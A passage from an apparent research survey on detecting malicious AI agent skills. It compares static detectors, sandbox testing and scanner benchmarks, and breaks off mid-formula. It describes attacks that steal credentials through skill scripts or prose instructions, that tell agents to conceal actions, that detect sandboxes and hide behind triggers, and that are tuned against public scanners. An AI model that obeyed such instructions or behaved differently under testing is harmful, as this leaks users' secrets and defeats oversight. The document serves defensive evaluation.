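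The second stage builds a graph. Its nodes represent files, operations, the things those operations act on (such as a path or a web address) and the values involved. Its edges show where data can flow. A program traces the flow through code in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go, and a model fills in links that the program can't establish. In the example, the graph connects the credentials file to the upload.

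The third stage compares the graph with known attack patterns, such as reading a secret and then sending it out. A language model then receives a summary of the relevant part of the graph and interprets cases that the patterns don't settle. Wang and colleagues call the combination neuro-symbolic because it uses a neural network, the language model, alongside explicit rules.

They tested MalSkills on 100 malicious skills from reported ClawHub incidents and 100 popular benign ones. Cisco's scanner, with its language model switched on, came closest of the five rival tools. It found 93 of the malicious skills to MalSkills' 92 but had a false-positive rate of 23%, compared with 5%. The team then removed one component of MalSkills at a time:

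| Version of MalSkills | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95% | 92% | 5% |
| Without rule-based extraction | 100% | 27% | 0% |
| Without model-based extraction | 95% | 91% | 5% |
| Without pattern matching on the graph | 95% | 92% | 5% |
| Without the model's final reasoning | 63% | 82% | 49% |

On this benchmark, rules accounted for nearly all the useful extraction and a model for nearly all the useful judging. Removing the symbolic reasoning did not change the results. Wang and colleagues argue that symbolic reasoning still makes large scans cheaper and more stable, and that model-based extraction will matter more as attacks become subtler. Their benchmark can't confirm either point because it contains only known attacks.

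Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of model. Replacing GPT-5.3-Codex with Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered recall to 70% and raised the false-positive rate to 14%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite found 95% of the malicious skills but flagged 24% of the benign ones.

The team also ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and reviewers manually confirmed 400 as malicious. On ClawHub, the source of the benchmark, they confirmed 230 of 252 flagged skills (91%), compared with 170 of 368 (46%) on the other six registries. The detector may therefore suit ClawHub's attacks better than those elsewhere, although the registries may also differ in how many malicious skills they hold.

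Wu and colleagues extract facts for a different comparison, which they call Behavioral Integrity Verification (BIV). They define 29 capabilities in seven categories, such as reading a sensitive file, sending a credential or telling the agent to conceal something. For each skill, BIV builds two sets:

- D, the capabilities that the metadata and description declare
- A, the capabilities that the code and instructions use

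The undeclared capabilities are those in A but not in D (written A \ D), and the unused declarations are D \ A. BIV also records data flows, for example from an environment setting through an encoding step to a network request.

D comes from a parser that reads the structured fields and a model that reads the description. A comes from programs that analyse the code and a model that reads the instructions. The model must quote a passage for every capability it reports, and a program discards the capability if the passage isn't in the skill. This check removes 5.7% of the capabilities the model reports.

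A judge then receives both the evidence and the skill. A program also calculates a risk level from the evidence, and if the level is high or critical, BIV labels the skill malicious regardless of the judge's verdict. This override caught the presentation skill with the hidden command line. The judge labelled it safe, but the program had found that the script decoded text and ran it as code, neither of which the skill declared.

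On the 906 skills, BIV had a precision of 97%, a recall of 93% and a false-positive rate of 2.2%. The plain judge used the same model, Opus 4.6, but had a recall of only 69%, which suggests that BIV's higher recall comes from the extracted evidence and the veto. The behavioural analysis component of Cisco's scanner had a recall of 35% and a false-positive rate of 18%.

However, Wu and colleagues generated 360 of the 404 malicious skills themselves, using other researchers' published methods. On the 44 real ones, BIV's recall was 64%, twice that of the plain judge but far below the headline figure. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, BIV found 38 of the 44 instead of 28, although such a small sample is weak evidence of which model is better.

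Neither paper reports a cost per skill. BIV is probably more expensive than SkillSieve because it lacks SkillSieve's cheap first layer, which handles most skills without a language model.

### The two expense-report variants under BIV

Readers can follow both malicious variants through the pipeline using BIV's published rules. The outcomes below assume that the lines added in the script variant are written plainly.

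| Step | Performed by | Script variant | Prose variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the declared capabilities | Parser and model | Read files, contact the network, write files | The same three |
| Analyse the script | Program | Also reads a secret from the environment and sends it | Only the declared capabilities |
| Read the instructions | Model | Nothing new | May record that the agent sends a credential |
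| Compare the two sets | Program | Undeclared access to a secret | Undeclared sending of a credential, if the model recorded it |
| Calculate the risk level | Program | High or critical | Medium at most, if there is only one sign |
| Judge the skill | Model | Cannot change the result | Decides the result |

BIV should catch the script variant even if every model involved misses it, because deterministic steps find the undeclared access and trigger the veto.

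Detecting the prose variant depends on models throughout. BIV caps the risk level at medium if the only evidence comes from the instructions and there are fewer than two signs. This keeps a benign skill from being rejected over one misread sentence, but it also means that one sign can't trigger the veto here. If the model records two signs, such as sending a credential and an instruction to leak data, the level can rise to high. In either case, a model has to flag the sentence about the reference number as a problem.

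Another limitation of BIV's script analysis is that it records whether a script contacts the network but not which host. Suppose the honest skill used a paid exchange-rate service and declared that it reads an API key and sends it. BIV would record the same capabilities for a malicious version that sent the key to the attacker's server.

### Why reasoning over extracted facts is not sound

Like the sound analyses described earlier, MalSkills and BIV apply exact rules to facts about a skill. The rules may be flawless. For example, if A contains a capability that D lacks, subtracting D from A will always reveal it. But exact rules don't make a detector sound, because soundness is a claim about the skill and the rules are applied only to the extracted facts.

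Let R be the set of capabilities that the skill can actually use. If BIV finds that A ⊆ D, we can conclude that R ⊆ D only if R ⊆ A, meaning that the extraction missed nothing. A language model can't guarantee this. If it overlooks the extra sentence in the prose variant, A will not include sending a credential. The comparison will then correctly report that A and D match, but the conclusion that R ⊆ D will be wrong.

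In practice, BIV often misses capabilities. Wu and colleagues had a panel of three models check its extraction on 69 skills, and estimated that it found roughly 65–70% of the capabilities. Some are missed because BIV requires exact quotations, so it sometimes removes a correct claim that the model misquoted. That is reasonable for a heuristic detector, which has to keep false alarms down, but a sound analyser has to keep every possibility that it can't rule out.

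The deterministic extractors also have gaps. Wu and colleagues assume that their code analysers are "sound with respect to their pattern set", meaning that they find every operation on a list. The analysers can still miss operations that aren't on the list and functions that a script chooses by name at run time. For JavaScript and shell scripts, BIV also misses data flows between files.

Better extraction could close some of these gaps for code, where the programming language defines what each command does. Prose has no such definition, so there is no agreed set R to compare a model's answer with. This problem also affects the labels in test collections. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of malicious skills, confirmed code attacks mainly from the system calls the skills made when they ran. Prose attacks leave no such trace, so a language model judged whether the agent's behaviour had changed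 as the attacker intended.

### Undeclared behaviour and careless authors

A mismatch between a skill's description and its behaviour is often an honest mistake. Authors copy a template that lists permissions they never use, add a helper function without updating the description, or forget to declare something, such as the backup rates host in the expense-report example.

To measure how often this happens, Wu and colleagues ran BIV on 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry. They found 250,706 mismatches and classified 163,754 of them by likely cause. They attributed 81.1% to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. The most common single cause was a documentation error, at 38.2%.

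The exact split is uncertain because nobody checked the labels against what the skills' authors had intended. A set of 15 rules assigned 46% of the labels, and a language model assigned the rest. The first rule labels any undeclared attempt to override the agent's instructions, or to make it conceal something, as hostile, which helps explain why 96% of the mismatches in that category were labelled hostile. The 81.1% also includes about 8,000 mismatches that the classifier could not place on either side.

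Among the other categories, Wu and colleagues' classifier labelled as hostile 10% of mismatches over file access, 37% over network access, 56% over credentials, and 90% over code that decoded hidden text and then ran it. These differences make sense because many honest scripts read files that their descriptions don't mention, while few need to hide the code they run. An installer that rejected every mismatch would mostly reject skills from honest authors.

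Carelessly written skills can be dangerous even when they aren't malicious. *Scan Before You Install* (October 2026) reports a scan of 2,197 skills for weaknesses that a third party could exploit. Three outside analysts confirmed 53 of the scanner's 59 findings, a precision of 89.8%. The confirmed findings represented 41 distinct vulnerabilities, and the researchers built a demonstration attack for each. In 21 of the 41, an attacker who could supply content to the skill could control the code or commands it ran.

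## Running a skill in a sandbox before installing it

Scanners and language-model judges must predict a skill's behaviour from its files. In dynamic analysis, a tester installs the skill on an isolated machine, called a sandbox, lets an agent use it and records what happens. This is especially attractive for testing the skill's written instructions, because the tester can see what one model did after reading SKILL.md.

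### A test run

The details differ between research teams, but a run usually goes like this:

1. The tester starts a disposable container with an agent and the skill inside, and plants decoy secrets. The team behind *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) put fake credentials in environment variables, in configuration files and in the login parameters that a skill's documentation described.
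2. The tester gives the agent an ordinary task that fits the skill's advertised purpose, such as claiming last month's travel costs.
3. Monitoring software records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a host. The builders of *MalSkillBench* traced every program that the agent started, directly or indirectly, for up to six minutes.
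4. Fixed rules, a language model or a person decides whether the record contains harmful behaviour.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much sandbox evidence helps models identify malicious skills. The same models judged 140 skills (80 malicious and 60 benign) from the files alone and then with the sandbox evidence added. Recall rose from 68% to 79%, and false alarms fell from 21 to 5. Some of the evidence recorded steps that the sandbox agent never carried out, because the team had told it to skip dangerous steps and log them as blocked.

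### How SkillDetonate works

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillDetonate, a more elaborate sandbox built at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. It runs an unmodified coding agent, OpenCode, with a DeepSeek model. The verdict comes from rules applied to system calls, not from the agent's own assessment of the skill.

The first of SkillDetonate's two main mechanisms handles instructions that don't exist until the skill runs. A malicious skill can arrive with a harmless SKILL.md containing an instruction to run a small decoder, which unpacks the real instructions into a second file, WORKFLOW.md. SkillDetonate treats every file that appears in the skill's folder during the run as part of the skill. If the file has an extension used for instructions, such as .md, SkillDetonate feeds its text back into the same agent session, and the agent acts on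 it as if it had come with the package. Ji and colleagues call this on-demand closure lift. It wouldn't lift instructions from a web page, where the ClawHavoc attackers kept their macOS command, so the agent would have to follow the link itself to reach them.

The second mechanism is taint analysis during the run. SkillDetonate places a software layer between the sandbox and its files, using a Linux facility called FUSE, and this layer answers each request to read a file in one of three ways:

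- For a file in the skill's own folder, it returns the real contents.
- For a sensitive file elsewhere, such as an SSH key or a .env file of settings, it returns a marker such as `#data1` in place of the secret.
- For anything else, it reports that the file doesn't exist.

SkillDetonate then follows the marked data. It uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel, to record which files each process reads and writes. A process that reads marked data becomes tainted, and so does every file it writes afterwards. Because the taint follows these reads and writes and not the text itself, compressing or encrypting the data doesn't remove it. SkillDetonate also tracks individual values within a single process.

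The model's context is harder to monitor, because nobody can trace a secret through a language model's calculations. The model therefore sees the marker `#data1` instead of the real key. If it later writes a command containing `#data1`, that text must have come from the sensitive file. This only works if the marker stays recognisable, so an instruction to spell the key backwards might defeat it.

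The verdict comes from checking the record against two policies. The confidentiality policy forbids marked data from reaching any host that isn't on a trusted list. The integrity policy allows the skill to write only to approved folders and forbids it from installing or running programs from untrusted sources. This covers attacks like ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites, which install malware before they steal anything.

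### Following the API key

In the script variant of expense-report, the added lines read an API key from the user's environment settings. Ji and colleagues describe markers for files, which may not cover a key already loaded into a process's environment, so this example assumes that the script reads the key from a .env file. The skill's author has also tried to hide the theft by encoding the key and passing it to a second program.

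1. The agent reads SKILL.md and starts the script.
2. The script opens the .env file. The file layer returns `#data1`, and SkillDetonate marks the script's process as tainted.
3. The script encodes the value and saves it in a temporary file in the skill's folder. The text `#data1` is no longer visible, but a tainted process wrote the file, so the file is tainted too.
4. The script starts `curl`, a program for sending web requests. It reads the temporary file and becomes tainted.
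5. `curl` connects to the attacker's host, which isn't on the trusted list. SkillDetonate reports a confidentiality violation and labels the skill malicious.

The tester still has to get the script to step 2, which means supplying sample receipts somewhere the script can read them. The receipts folder lies outside the skill's folder and isn't sensitive, so under the rules above it would appear not to exist. If the script stopped with an error at that point, the added lines would never run.

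The prose variant is harder to test because it relies on a key from earlier in the session, and a fresh sandbox session has no earlier conversation. If the tester types a key into the chat, it has no marker, because it didn't come from a file. If the tester instead keeps the key in a `.env` file and asks the agent to read it first, the model passes `#data1` to the script as the reference, and the script sends it to the rates host. SkillDetonate misses this theft if the tester has put the skill's declared host on the trusted list. Otherwise it catches the theft, but it would also flag an honest skill that sends a legitimate key to a paid exchange-rate service.

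### Results and cost

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on 150 synthetic malicious skills and 50 benign ones, each in its original form and two disguised forms, for a total of 450 malicious and 150 benign samples. SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of the malicious samples (435) and flagged 2% of the benign ones (three). The 2% is a rough estimate because it is based on only three false alarms and 50 distinct skills.

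The test of SkillDetonate on real attacks used 622 of the 703 skills that the *MalSkillBench* team had collected from public registries, leaving out those whose harmful behaviour could not be reproduced in a Linux sandbox. SkillDetonate detected 87.3% of the 622 on average across the three forms. On the original forms alone, it detected about 545. If the 81 excluded skills count as misses, as they would for someone relying on this sandbox, that rate falls to about 78%. The collection is also narrow, because two accounts published 81% of it, according to *MalSkillBench*.

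The table compares SkillDetonate with Cisco's scanner and with a plain judge, in which the same agent and model were asked only whether the skill was malicious. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes and providers charge for.

| | SkillDetonate | Cisco's scanner | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks detected, original form | 98.0% | 64.0% | 55.3% |
| Real malicious skills detected, original form | 87.6% | 98.6% | 84.1% |
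| Benign skills flagged, original form | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Benign samples flagged, all three forms | 2.0% | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| Time per skill | 153 seconds | 21 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Tokens per skill | 14,100 | 5,600 | 2,600 |

On undisguised real skills, Cisco's scanner detected more attacks than SkillDetonate and took about a seventh of the time. The reason to use the sandbox is its performance on disguised skills, where the scanner's detection rate for real attacks fell to about 10% while SkillDetonate's stayed above 83%.

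Ji and colleagues also removed each mechanism in turn. When new instructions were not fed back, detection of packed synthetic skills fell from 95% to 30%. Without taint analysis, detection hardly changed, but the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%, because many benign skills touch a sensitive file or use the network without sending the file over it.

Testing every skill this way would be practical for a marketplace. *MalSkillBench* reports that ClawHub has over 64,000 skills. At 153 seconds each, testing them all would take one machine about 113 days, or 100 machines a little over a day. One machine could test about 560 new skills a day.

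### What a run can establish

A decoy key arriving at an undeclared host is strong evidence against a skill. The theft is on record for others to check, and a harmless-sounding comment in the code can't explain it away. The tester still has to rule out that the agent sent the key on its own initiative. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) does this by running each task with and without the skill from the same starting state and discarding any effect that appears in both. Without this comparison, the average false-positive rate rose from about 3% to 10%.

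Even confirming a skill's effect doesn't always show whether its author intended harm. One skill that Li and colleagues tested was described as deleting its temporary files only after the user confirmed, but its script deleted them without asking. SkillSentry labelled it malicious, although a careless author could have written the same script.

A run that detects nothing is much weaker evidence. With most of the real malicious skills that SkillDetonate missed, the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out. Others needed a live server or an account that the sandbox lacked, and a few ran past the 15-minute limit. Ji and colleagues say none of these misses reflects a flaw in SkillDetonate's design. That may be fair, but a marketplace that relied on the verdict would have published all of these skills.

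Sandbox results also depend on the model. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) ran its sandbox tests with GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old. A current model might follow instructions that GPT-3.5-turbo ignored or refuse ones that it obeyed. Attacks written in prose are especially hard to confirm. *MalSkillBench* ran newly generated attacks in a sandbox and confirmed 94.5% of those in code but only 75.8% of those in prose, although it counted a prose attack as confirmed even if the agent noticed and refused it.

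In *Runtime Skill Audit*, Lan and Xiao (2026) describe a skill for tidying reports whose harmful behaviour depends on both the prompt and the model. If the user's text contains a word such as "continuity" or "archive", the skill's script sends the file with the agent's login details to a remote server. In their test, the agent read the script and refused to run it. Their auditor gives this outcome a separate verdict, "harmful blocked", and counts the skill as malicious. SkillDetonate would probably have called it safe because no forbidden system call took place, but a user with a more compliant model could still have lost the file.

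A tester can avoid some of this confusion by not passing a skill just because no harm was observed. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) counts a suspicion as refuted only if the run reaches the suspicious code under complete monitoring and the predicted harm doesn't follow. If the agent refuses, the run times out or the trigger never occurs, the result is "inconclusive".

### The arithmetic of repeated runs

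Running a skill several times can expose a harmful step that a single run misses. If the step occurs independently in a fraction p of runs, the probability that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For example, if the model complies with the prose variant's extra sentence in 20% of runs, the probability that ten runs all miss the leak is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

The number of runs grows quickly as p shrinks. The times below assume 153 seconds per run, one after another.

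| Share of runs with the harmful step (p) | Chance that 10 runs all miss it | Chance that 100 runs all miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | Almost zero | 14 | 36 minutes |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 29 | 74 minutes |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 299 | 13 hours |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 2,995 | 5 days |

The formula also implies that, after n quiet runs, p could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Thirty quiet runs are therefore compatible with a leak in one session out of ten, and 300 with a leak in one out of a hundred. At a rate of one in a hundred, a skill would leak about 100 times in 10,000 sessions.

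### When the attacker chooses the trigger

The formula holds only if the harmful step is as likely in the sandbox as on a user's machine and the runs are independent. These assumptions are reasonable when the randomness comes from the model, as in the prose variant. They fail when the skill's author decides when the harm occurs. The expense script could send the key only after a certain date or from its fiftieth use. Then p is 0 in every test and may be 1 on a user's laptop. The chance of missing the theft in testing is (1 − 0)^n = 1, however many runs there are.

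Repetition also fails when every run takes place in the same sandbox. Suppose that the trigger needs something on the machine, such as a cryptocurrency wallet, and that the tester's one standard sandbox includes it with probability q. If it does, the harm occurs in a fraction p of runs. The chance that n runs all miss it is:

(1 − q) + q(1 − p)^n

More runs shrink only the second term. If q is 30%, the chance of missing the harm never falls below 70%, however many runs there are. An attacker who knows how the sandbox is set up can make the harm depend on something the sandbox lacks, which makes q zero.

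A malicious skill could recognise SkillDetonate fairly easily. Most files outside the skill's folder appear to be missing, and the "secret" in the .env file reads `#data1`, which looks nothing like an API key. A script could check for either sign and behave harmlessly if it finds one. The skill's written instructions can also ask the agent to work out whether it is in a sandbox and, if so, to skip certain steps. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that no sandbox is guaranteed to expose every behaviour an attacker has hidden behind a condition. They suggest more varied and realistic environments, repeated runs with different prompts, and an agent specially trained to follow every instruction it reads.

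Extra runs are more useful if the scanner looks for the trigger first. SkillSentry reads the skill's files for behaviour that its purpose doesn't require, works out what would trigger it, and builds an environment with exactly that condition, such as a decoy credentials file. It found 96% and 95% of the malicious skills on two benchmarks, while unguided runs found only 8% and 4%, though the round percentages suggest that Li and colleagues tested unguided runs on just a few dozen skills. The guidance takes a lot of computation, about 190,000 input tokens per skill on one benchmark, and it works only if the files reveal the trigger. When the researchers disguised the attacks as ordinary programming mistakes, SkillSentry found 76% of them.

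Attackers in these studies mostly tried to fool scanners rather than sandboxes. Lan and Xiao rewrote 20 malicious skills over several rounds, and their sandbox still caught 19 or 20 each time, but they selected the rewrites that best evaded static detectors. Ji and colleagues likewise designed their two disguises to defeat tools that read files. An attacker who selected the rewrites that the sandbox missed would probably evade it more often.

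## How well detection works, and what the error rates mean

Every recall or precision figure depends on a collection of skills already labelled malicious or benign. Researchers may label a skill by relying on incident reports, watching it run, reading its files, or writing the attack themselves. Each method leaves some skills out, and the error rates apply to a marketplace only as far as the collection resembles it.

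### How researchers confirmed 157 malicious skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, tried to find the malicious skills in two whole registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. In static triage, they searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, using regular expressions for the scripts and adding GPT-5.2 for the prose. At least one pattern matched in 4,287 skills (4.4%).
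2. They ran each of these candidates in a container with decoy credentials, three to five times with different inputs and a 60-second limit. In 762 cases they saw a warning sign, such as a connection to an undocumented domain.
3. Two researchers independently read the logs and code of all 762 and compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both considered this at least "probable", which left 157.

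The dataset has three tiers: the snapshot of 98,380 skills, the 4,287 candidates and the 157 confirmed malicious skills. The team published labels for the confirmed tier but gives the malicious files only to researchers who apply for them. The registries have since removed all 157.

One publisher made 85 of the 157 skills. Each imitated a different brand, and all shared 26 identical lines. The reviewers found undocumented abilities in 115 skills. Most of the attackers wanted data. A group of 110 skills downloaded and ran remote code without trying to override the agent's instructions, 16 tried to override the instructions without downloading and running remote code, and eight did both. Liu, Chen and colleagues traced 84% of the individual vulnerabilities to SKILL.md. That file can contain shell commands as well as sentences, so these weren't necessarily attacks through language. The four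 patterns that involve manipulating the agent made up a third of the total.

The 157 confirmed malicious skills are a minimum, because skills that matched no pattern never reached the sandbox, and any that waited longer than a minute to act would have passed it. To estimate how many they had missed, the researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and classed 93.2% of those reviewed as malware whose trigger had not occurred. If that rate held for all 4,130, the registries would have contained about 4,100 malicious skills, 26 times the confirmed number.

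This estimate is hard to reconcile with the team's other results. Of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, 605 had shown a warning sign in the sandbox, and the reviewers judged most of those to be benign tools. A random sample of 413 should include about 60 of the 605, more than 30 of them benign, but the reviewers reported only about 20 benign tools. The true number is probably well above 157, but these data don't show by how much.

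The team also reports 99.6% precision for its pipeline, based on 150 malicious and 150 benign skills. The malicious ones came from the 157 that the same pipeline had confirmed, and the benign ones from skills in which static triage had found nothing. The test therefore left out the difficult cases, such as legitimate security tools that handle credentials.

### Vulnerable and malicious are different counts

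Yi Liu also led the earlier survey, *Agent Skills in the Wild*, which produced a much more alarming number. Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from the same two registries in December 2025 and analysed 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short skills and other unsuitable ones. Their SkillScan pipeline found at least one vulnerability in 8,126 of these, or 26.1%. They sorted the flagged skills by the most serious pattern in each:

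- 12.8% of all analysed skills had only low-severity patterns, such as not fixing the versions of their dependencies.
- 8.1% had a medium-severity pattern, such as sending data to an outside address, which could be careless or hostile.
- 5.2% had a high-severity pattern, such as disguised code or the collection of API keys, which the team considered a strong sign of malice.

A vulnerable skill could lead to harm, whatever its author intended. The author can often fix it by changing a line, but a registry has to remove a malicious skill. Even the 5.2% isn't a count of malicious skills, because severity describes the pattern found in a skill, not the author's purpose. The researchers examined the 87 riskiest skills by hand and found clear signs of malice in 23. If 5.2% of skills were malicious, the later snapshot of 98,380 would contain about 5,100 malicious skills, but behavioural verification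 confirmed 157.

Detection errors also do less damage when counting something common. If a tool flags a share q of skills, with recall r and false-positive rate f, the true share can be estimated as:

(q − f) / (r − f)

SkillScan's recall was 82.5% and its false-positive rate 5.8%. Correcting the 26.1% of skills it flagged for both error rates gives (0.261 − 0.058) / (0.825 − 0.058), or 26.5%, because the missed skills and the false alarms almost cancel. In a search for 157 malicious skills among 98,380, the same false-positive rate would produce about 5,700 false alarms.

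### What a flag means when malicious skills are rare

Suppose a better scanner has a recall of 92.59% and a false-positive rate of 1.4%. These rates come from research on static analysis and are only illustrative, so the results below don't describe how any scanner has performed on these registries.

Among the 98,380 skills, the scanner would flag about 145 of the 157 malicious ones. It would also flag 1.4% of the other 98,223, or about 1,375. About one in ten of the 1,520 flagged skills would be malicious.

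On early ClawHub, by contrast, Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. The same scanner would flag about 316 of those and 35 benign skills, so roughly nine in ten flagged skills would be malicious.

The general formula, where p is the share of skills that are malicious, is:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

A flag from this scanner multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by r/f, or about 66. In the two registries, the odds rise from 1:626 to roughly 1:9.5. On ClawHub, they rise from about 1:7 to 9:1.

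The share of ClawHub skills that are malicious is uncertain. *MalSkillBench* cites a count by Snyk, which confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco figure from March of over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry. Koi counted 824, but that was about 8% of the 10,700 skills on ClawHub by mid-February. The table uses Snyk's count as a middle case and assumes one payload per skill.

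| Malicious skills in the collection | Share malicious | Flagged skills that are malicious | Unflagged skills that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 157 of 98,380 (two registries) | 0.16% | 10% | 1 in 8,300 |
| 76 of 3,984 (ClawHub, Snyk) | 1.9% | 56% | 1 in 690 |
| 341 of 2,857 (ClawHub, Koi Security) | 11.9% | 90% | 1 in 99 |

Where malicious skills are more common, a scanner's alarms are more likely to be correct, but the skills it passes are also more likely to be malicious. On early ClawHub, a user who installed 99 skills that this scanner passed could expect one of them to be malicious.

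The 157 confirmed malicious skills are a minimum, so the 10% share of flagged skills that are malicious is too. If the two registries held ten times as many malicious skills, about half of the flagged ones would be malicious. With only the confirmed 157, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 6,000 for nine in ten flags to be correct. People could check the flags by hand, but Liu, Wang and colleagues needed 15 to 30 minutes to label each skill, so reviewing 1,520 flagged skills would take 380 to 760 hours.

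### Wild, injected and generated test sets

Wild test sets contain skills that real attackers published, so they are the best evidence of how a scanner would have handled past attacks. However, they include only attacks that somebody noticed, and a few campaigns can dominate them. In the set of 157 malicious skills, a rule that flagged any skill that both harvests credentials and downloads a remote script would match 83 of the 85 brand imitations and five other skills. Its recall would be 56%, but most of the matches would come from one publisher.

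Different wild sets also contain different attacks. Of the 703 wild skills in *MalSkillBench*, 87% delivered malware, usually through a fake prerequisite. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes 131 confirmed malicious skills. Of these, 82 hid their attack behind a harmless cover story, and only 41% of those 82 were malicious installers.

To make an injected test set, researchers add an attack to real, benign software. They can then compare a scanner's verdicts on the altered and original versions to see whether it reacted to the attack or to something that was already there. In Hu and colleagues' tests, for example, Bandit also flagged most of the untouched repositories. Because researchers choose the attacks, an injected set can't show how often real attackers use each one.

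In a generated set, a language model writes the malicious samples from scratch. The researchers know what each sample is supposed to do and can produce rare attacks in large numbers. However, a sample that isn't embedded in a realistic skill may be unusually easy or hard to detect, and a scanner tuned on the set may learn patterns specific to the model that wrote it.

*MalSkillBench* combines injection and generation. It defines 108 kinds of attack by their route (code, prose or both), their harm, and how the attacker inserts them. For each kind, a model received examples of real malicious code or prompt injections and worked them into a skill based on a popular benign one. After sandbox tests, 3,214 of the 3,757 candidates remained. This method gives rare attacks enough weight to show which kinds a scanner misses, but the tests also removed attacks whose trigger didn't occur during the run.

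The benign half of a test set matters as much as the malicious half. *MalSkillBench* uses 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, all of which had passed the marketplace's screening. That screening relies on VirusTotal, so skills that VirusTotal flags would mostly be missing, and VirusTotal's false-positive rate on this set is bound to look low. *Scan Before You Install* points out that existing benchmarks consist mainly of deliberately malicious skills, so they don't measure how scanners handle accidental weaknesses.

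### Scanners compared on the same skills

*MalSkillBench*, published in June 2026, is the most useful independent comparison because it tested 12 scanner configurations on the same 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. The table shows six of those configurations. The last two columns apply each scanner's error rates to the prevalence figures above.

| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in the benchmark | Precision at 157 in 98,380 | Precision at 341 in 2,857 |
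|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 80.5% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 71.4% | 0.4% | 26% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 84.6% | 0.9% | 43% |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% | 78.5% | 0.6% | 33% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% | 93.2% | 2.2% | 65% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 26% | 97% |

Precision looks high in the benchmark because half of its skills are malicious. In a registry like the two that Liu, Chen and colleagues studied, more than 99% of the flags from the three scanners with the best recall would be false alarms. VirusTotal has far better precision, but it misses almost four in five malicious skills, and the benchmark's choice of benign skills probably helps its result. Recall alone isn't a reliable guide either, since Attention Tracker, a tool for detecting prompt injection, had perfect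 recall because it flagged every skill in the benchmark.

The ranking changes with the test set. On the 703 wild skills alone, VirusTotal's recall rises from 21.6% to 87.9%, while AI-Infra-Guard's falls from 86.6% to 74.0%. Those results put VirusTotal among the best scanners for wild skills, but it caught 99.3% of those that delivered malware and only 9.1% of those that stole credentials.

Prose attacks are still harder for most of these scanners to detect than code attacks. AI-Infra-Guard detected 99.2% of code attacks but 74.8% of prose attacks, and only 35.8% of the prose attacks that inserted biased or false content into the agent's output. Sentry's scanner was the exception. It detected 97.6% of prose attacks but also flagged almost a quarter of the benign skills. The testers got working malicious skills past every one of these deployed scanners.

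False-positive rates for a single product vary widely too. Cisco's scanner flagged 36.6% of these benign skills with its language model on, 23% of those in Wang and colleagues' tests, and 2% of those in Ji and colleagues'. The teams tested different benign skills, sometimes with different settings, so none of these figures can be taken as the scanner's general false-positive rate.

A smaller test, ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark*, shows what the false alarms look like. Eight scanners ranked skills by the number and severity of their findings, and AI agents then examined each scanner's top five. The agents found none of the 40 results malicious. In 31 cases the scanner had found a real pattern with a legitimate purpose, and many of these skills were security scanners that contained attack phrases to search for.

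The eight scanners' results also differed on three skills from a known malware campaign. The agentvet scanner detected all three, while Cisco's detected none. The comparison is limited because every scanner ran without a language model and no person is reported to have checked the agents' verdicts. Ranking by total findings also tends to put large skills first, so the top five are weak evidence of a scanner's overall precision.

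Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, ran NVIDIA's SkillSpector on the skills his company uses. The scanner rated 15 "safe", 23 "caution" and 15 "do not install", and almost all of the last group were official plugins from software vendors. One triggered a prompt-injection finding because it contained a warning to the agent about folders with names like "ignore previous instructions". Churchill concludes that people should read the findings but never let the scanner block installations automatically.

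That advice is sensible for the static mode he tested, although 53 skills from one company are a small and unusual sample. Many of the plugins teach an agent to write commands or other skills, so they discuss dangerous operations. Churchill also credits this kind of scanner with high recall, but his test couldn't measure that because it included no known malicious skills.

### Attackers who can test against the scanner

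Recall is measured on a fixed list of malicious skills, but an attacker can write new ones. Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners are free to download, so an attacker can run them privately, change a skill until it passes, and publish only that version. Even 100% recall on the benchmark wouldn't rule out such a version.

A simple calculation shows how quickly repeated attempts erode a high recall. Suppose that each new version of a skill has the same chance of passing as an average malicious skill in the test set, and that the results are independent. With recall r, the chance that at least one of k versions passes is:

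1 − r^k

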